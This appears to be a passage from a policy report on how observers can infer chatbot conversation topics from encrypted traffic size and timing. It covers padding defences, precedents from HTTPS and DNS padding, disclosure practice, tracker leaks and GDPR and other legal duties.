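States can block ECH, as Russia did with Cloudflare's version and as China has done with an earlier version since 2020. If a chatbot service requires ECH to hide its name, it may then stop loading for the people who most need privacy. The service could fall back to showing its name when ECH fails, but any state could then remove the protection by blocking ECH. AI providers therefore have good reason to decide country by country whether to require it. The risk of blocking doesn't justify leaving messages unpadded, because a padded answer looks much like any other web traffic and gives a censor little to block.

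### How earlier protections became normal

In 2010 most websites encrypted only their login and payment pages, or nothing at all. Their owners objected that encryption was slow, that certificates cost money, and that news pages contained nothing private. Two events weakened the last argument. In October 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over other customers' Facebook accounts, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much traffic American and British agencies were collecting. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocol designers should work against.

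Most sites switched to HTTPS only after encryption became cheap and Google began to put unencrypted sites at a disadvantage. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) helped to found, began issuing free certificates in 2015. Google started to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". By Google's count, the share of Chrome page loads that used HTTPS rose from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015 to at least 95 percent around 2020.

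Chatbots lack two of the things that helped move websites to HTTPS. Nobody has shown the public an equivalent of Firesheep, and no company is in the position browser makers were in. Chrome could warn people about an unencrypted page because the page loaded in Chrome. But many people use chatbots through the AI provider's own app, and no outside software checks how that app streams its text.

Encrypted DNS is a closer match because its standards address message length directly. Lookups are short, so their size can reveal the site even when encryption hides its name. In May 2016 the IETF published standards for encrypting lookups and for padding them. A 2018 IETF document recommended rounding each question up to a multiple of 128 bytes and each answer up to a multiple of 468 bytes. Padding spread without a public campaign because a few browser makers and DNS companies write most of the software,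 and their engineers had agreed on the sizes.

That history is also relevant to the worry that random padding creates false confidence. In 2020, a team led by Sandra Siby and, separately, Jonas Bushart and Christian Rossow showed that an observer could still recognise many websites from padded lookups. Their work showed how little padding guarantees, but DNS companies kept it because it adds little overhead and makes the observer's work harder. Chatbot padding could be treated the same way, if companies describe it honestly.

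The oldest comparison is with encrypted phone calls. In 2008, researchers showed that an observer could pick out particular phrases in some encrypted calls, because the software used more data for some sounds than for others. Four years later, in 2012, the IETF published guidance that singled out recorded messages, where an observer has only a short list of phrases to choose from. A medical chatbot with a limited set of answers is in much the same position. Weiss and colleagues published a similar finding about AI assistants in 2024.

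### Tests, reports and plain warnings

A company that adds padding and announces that the problem is solved may leave its users worse informed than before. Publishing test results would help prevent this. Pouryousef and colleagues released their recordings so that researchers can compare defences on the same data. These include no commercial services, so a company would still have to record its own service.

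An AI provider could test its defences against traffic analysis more easily than any outsider, because it runs the model and can generate as many test conversations as it needs without using customers' data. The most informative result to publish would be the number of false alarms an attack produces at a stated level of recall. The provider could include the date and model version, since a defence that works today may fail after the next update.

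Companies worried that publishing a bad result would invite attacks can fix the service first and publish afterwards, as security researchers already do. Withholding results wouldn't keep the method secret anyway, because McDonald and Bar Or have made their code public. A fairer worry is that companies would be evaluating their own services. Microsoft's assessment of its own padding has this weakness, and an outside tester would be more convincing.

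Deadlines for security reports are common elsewhere. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has for years given companies 90 days before it publishes. McDonald and Bar Or waited about five months, and some AI providers still hadn't replied. But OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid Weiss and colleagues rewards for their report.

A company given a deadline would have to say whether it intends to fix the problem and, if not, why, but it wouldn't have to fix it. The main burden is sorting through reports, many of which are now worthless. The makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward scheme in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports written with AI. A company can reasonably ask for a working demonstration, which McDonald and Bar Or offered on request.

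The easiest proposal is to tell users about the risk. Microsoft advises people not to discuss highly sensitive topics with chatbots on networks they don't trust, and to prefer AI providers that have fixed the problem. The second recommendation is hard to follow because no public list shows which services currently have a fix.

Browsers offer a model for this kind of notice. Chrome's private mode opens with a page explaining that an employer, school or internet provider may still see what the user does. But a 2018 study of 460 people by Yuxi Wu and colleagues found that such explanations left most misconceptions about private browsing in place. A badly written notice might also frighten people away from lawful questions. A sensible notice would separate what an observer can see for certain, such as the service's name and the time of use, from the topic, which an observer may be able to guess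 but can't be sure of.

### Whether something else matters more

An AI provider could fairly say that other leaks deserve its attention first. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health, law and education. It found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine passed on users' questions word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which can tie the conversation to a person.

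*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine well-known services and found the same kind of sharing. Some services also put no access control on links to conversations, so a tracker that received a link could read the whole conversation. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that about four-fifths of the outside services stayed active after a user rejected cookies.

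Stored conversations can also be exposed. The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI has forced the company to produce 20 million chats, although the court had it remove identifying details first (*private ai clouds are the future of inference*). Smaller hosts may be leaking prompts too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, has since disconnected three of them.

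The sharing of conversations with trackers is much better documented than any surveillance of chatbot traffic, and a tracker that receives the title "Early pregnancy symptoms" learns the topic without having to infer it from encrypted traffic. If a company could do only one thing, it should stop sending conversations to trackers. But companies can usually do both, because padding adds little overhead and different engineers usually handle the two problems. The leaks also reach different people, so removing trackers wouldn't stop a controlling partner who runs the home router from analyzing the traffic.

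Better protection at the AI provider's end would make traffic analysis more important. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it is testing private inference, which keeps a question encrypted until it reaches a protected machine, where only code that outsiders can check can read it. Companies that pass the question along would be unable to read it, but they would still see the size and timing of each message unless the protected machine disguised them, and those would be the main clues left.

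### Security duties in law

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it, including in transit, in proportion to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption and regular testing among the possible measures. The requirement applies both to the company that decides how to use the data and to any company that processes it on that company's behalf, so a symptom checker's maker and its AI provider would each be responsible for their own connection.

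A regulator could reasonably argue that the GDPR's security rules already require padding, at least for health apps. The risk has been public since 2024, padding costs little, and several large companies have adopted it, which is good evidence of the state of the art. A company could respond that nobody has shown the attack being used against real people and that padding only partly works. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the company has to show its measures were appropriate. An AI provider that had never tested its streaming for this leak would find that hard to show. Fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

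No data protection authority appears to have brought such a case, perhaps partly because nobody has complained. Oliveira and colleagues reported their findings on trackers to European regulators as well as to the companies, and Rijo writes that Spain's authority then asked for an EU-level review. Researchers who study chatbot traffic seem to have written only to the companies.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the ticket seller Fandango and the credit-score company Credit Karma, whose apps left data exposed in transit because they didn't check that they were connected to the right server. The FTC's complaints were about what someone on a public Wi-Fi network could have done. That makes the cases a useful precedent for a leak that no company can detect, but those apps had switched off a standard protection, whereas padding isn't yet standard.

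The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require makers of software products to protect the confidentiality of the data they transmit. It will also require them to have a policy for handling security reports, which would make one of the researchers' requests a legal duty for many apps. The Act doesn't set a deadline for answering these reports.

The main AI laws, the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, set no rule on the size or timing of the messages that a chatbot sends. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks on confidentiality, a phrase that could cover traffic analysis, but many general chatbots fall outside that category. For the most powerful models, the Act requires companies to protect the model and the equipment it runs on, rather than the user's conversation. California's law, in force since January 2026,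 deals with catastrophic risks and the theft of unreleased models. Technical standards and voluntary codes are more numerous and harder to survey, but Pouryousef and colleagues' September 2026 review of earlier work cites none that sets such a rule.
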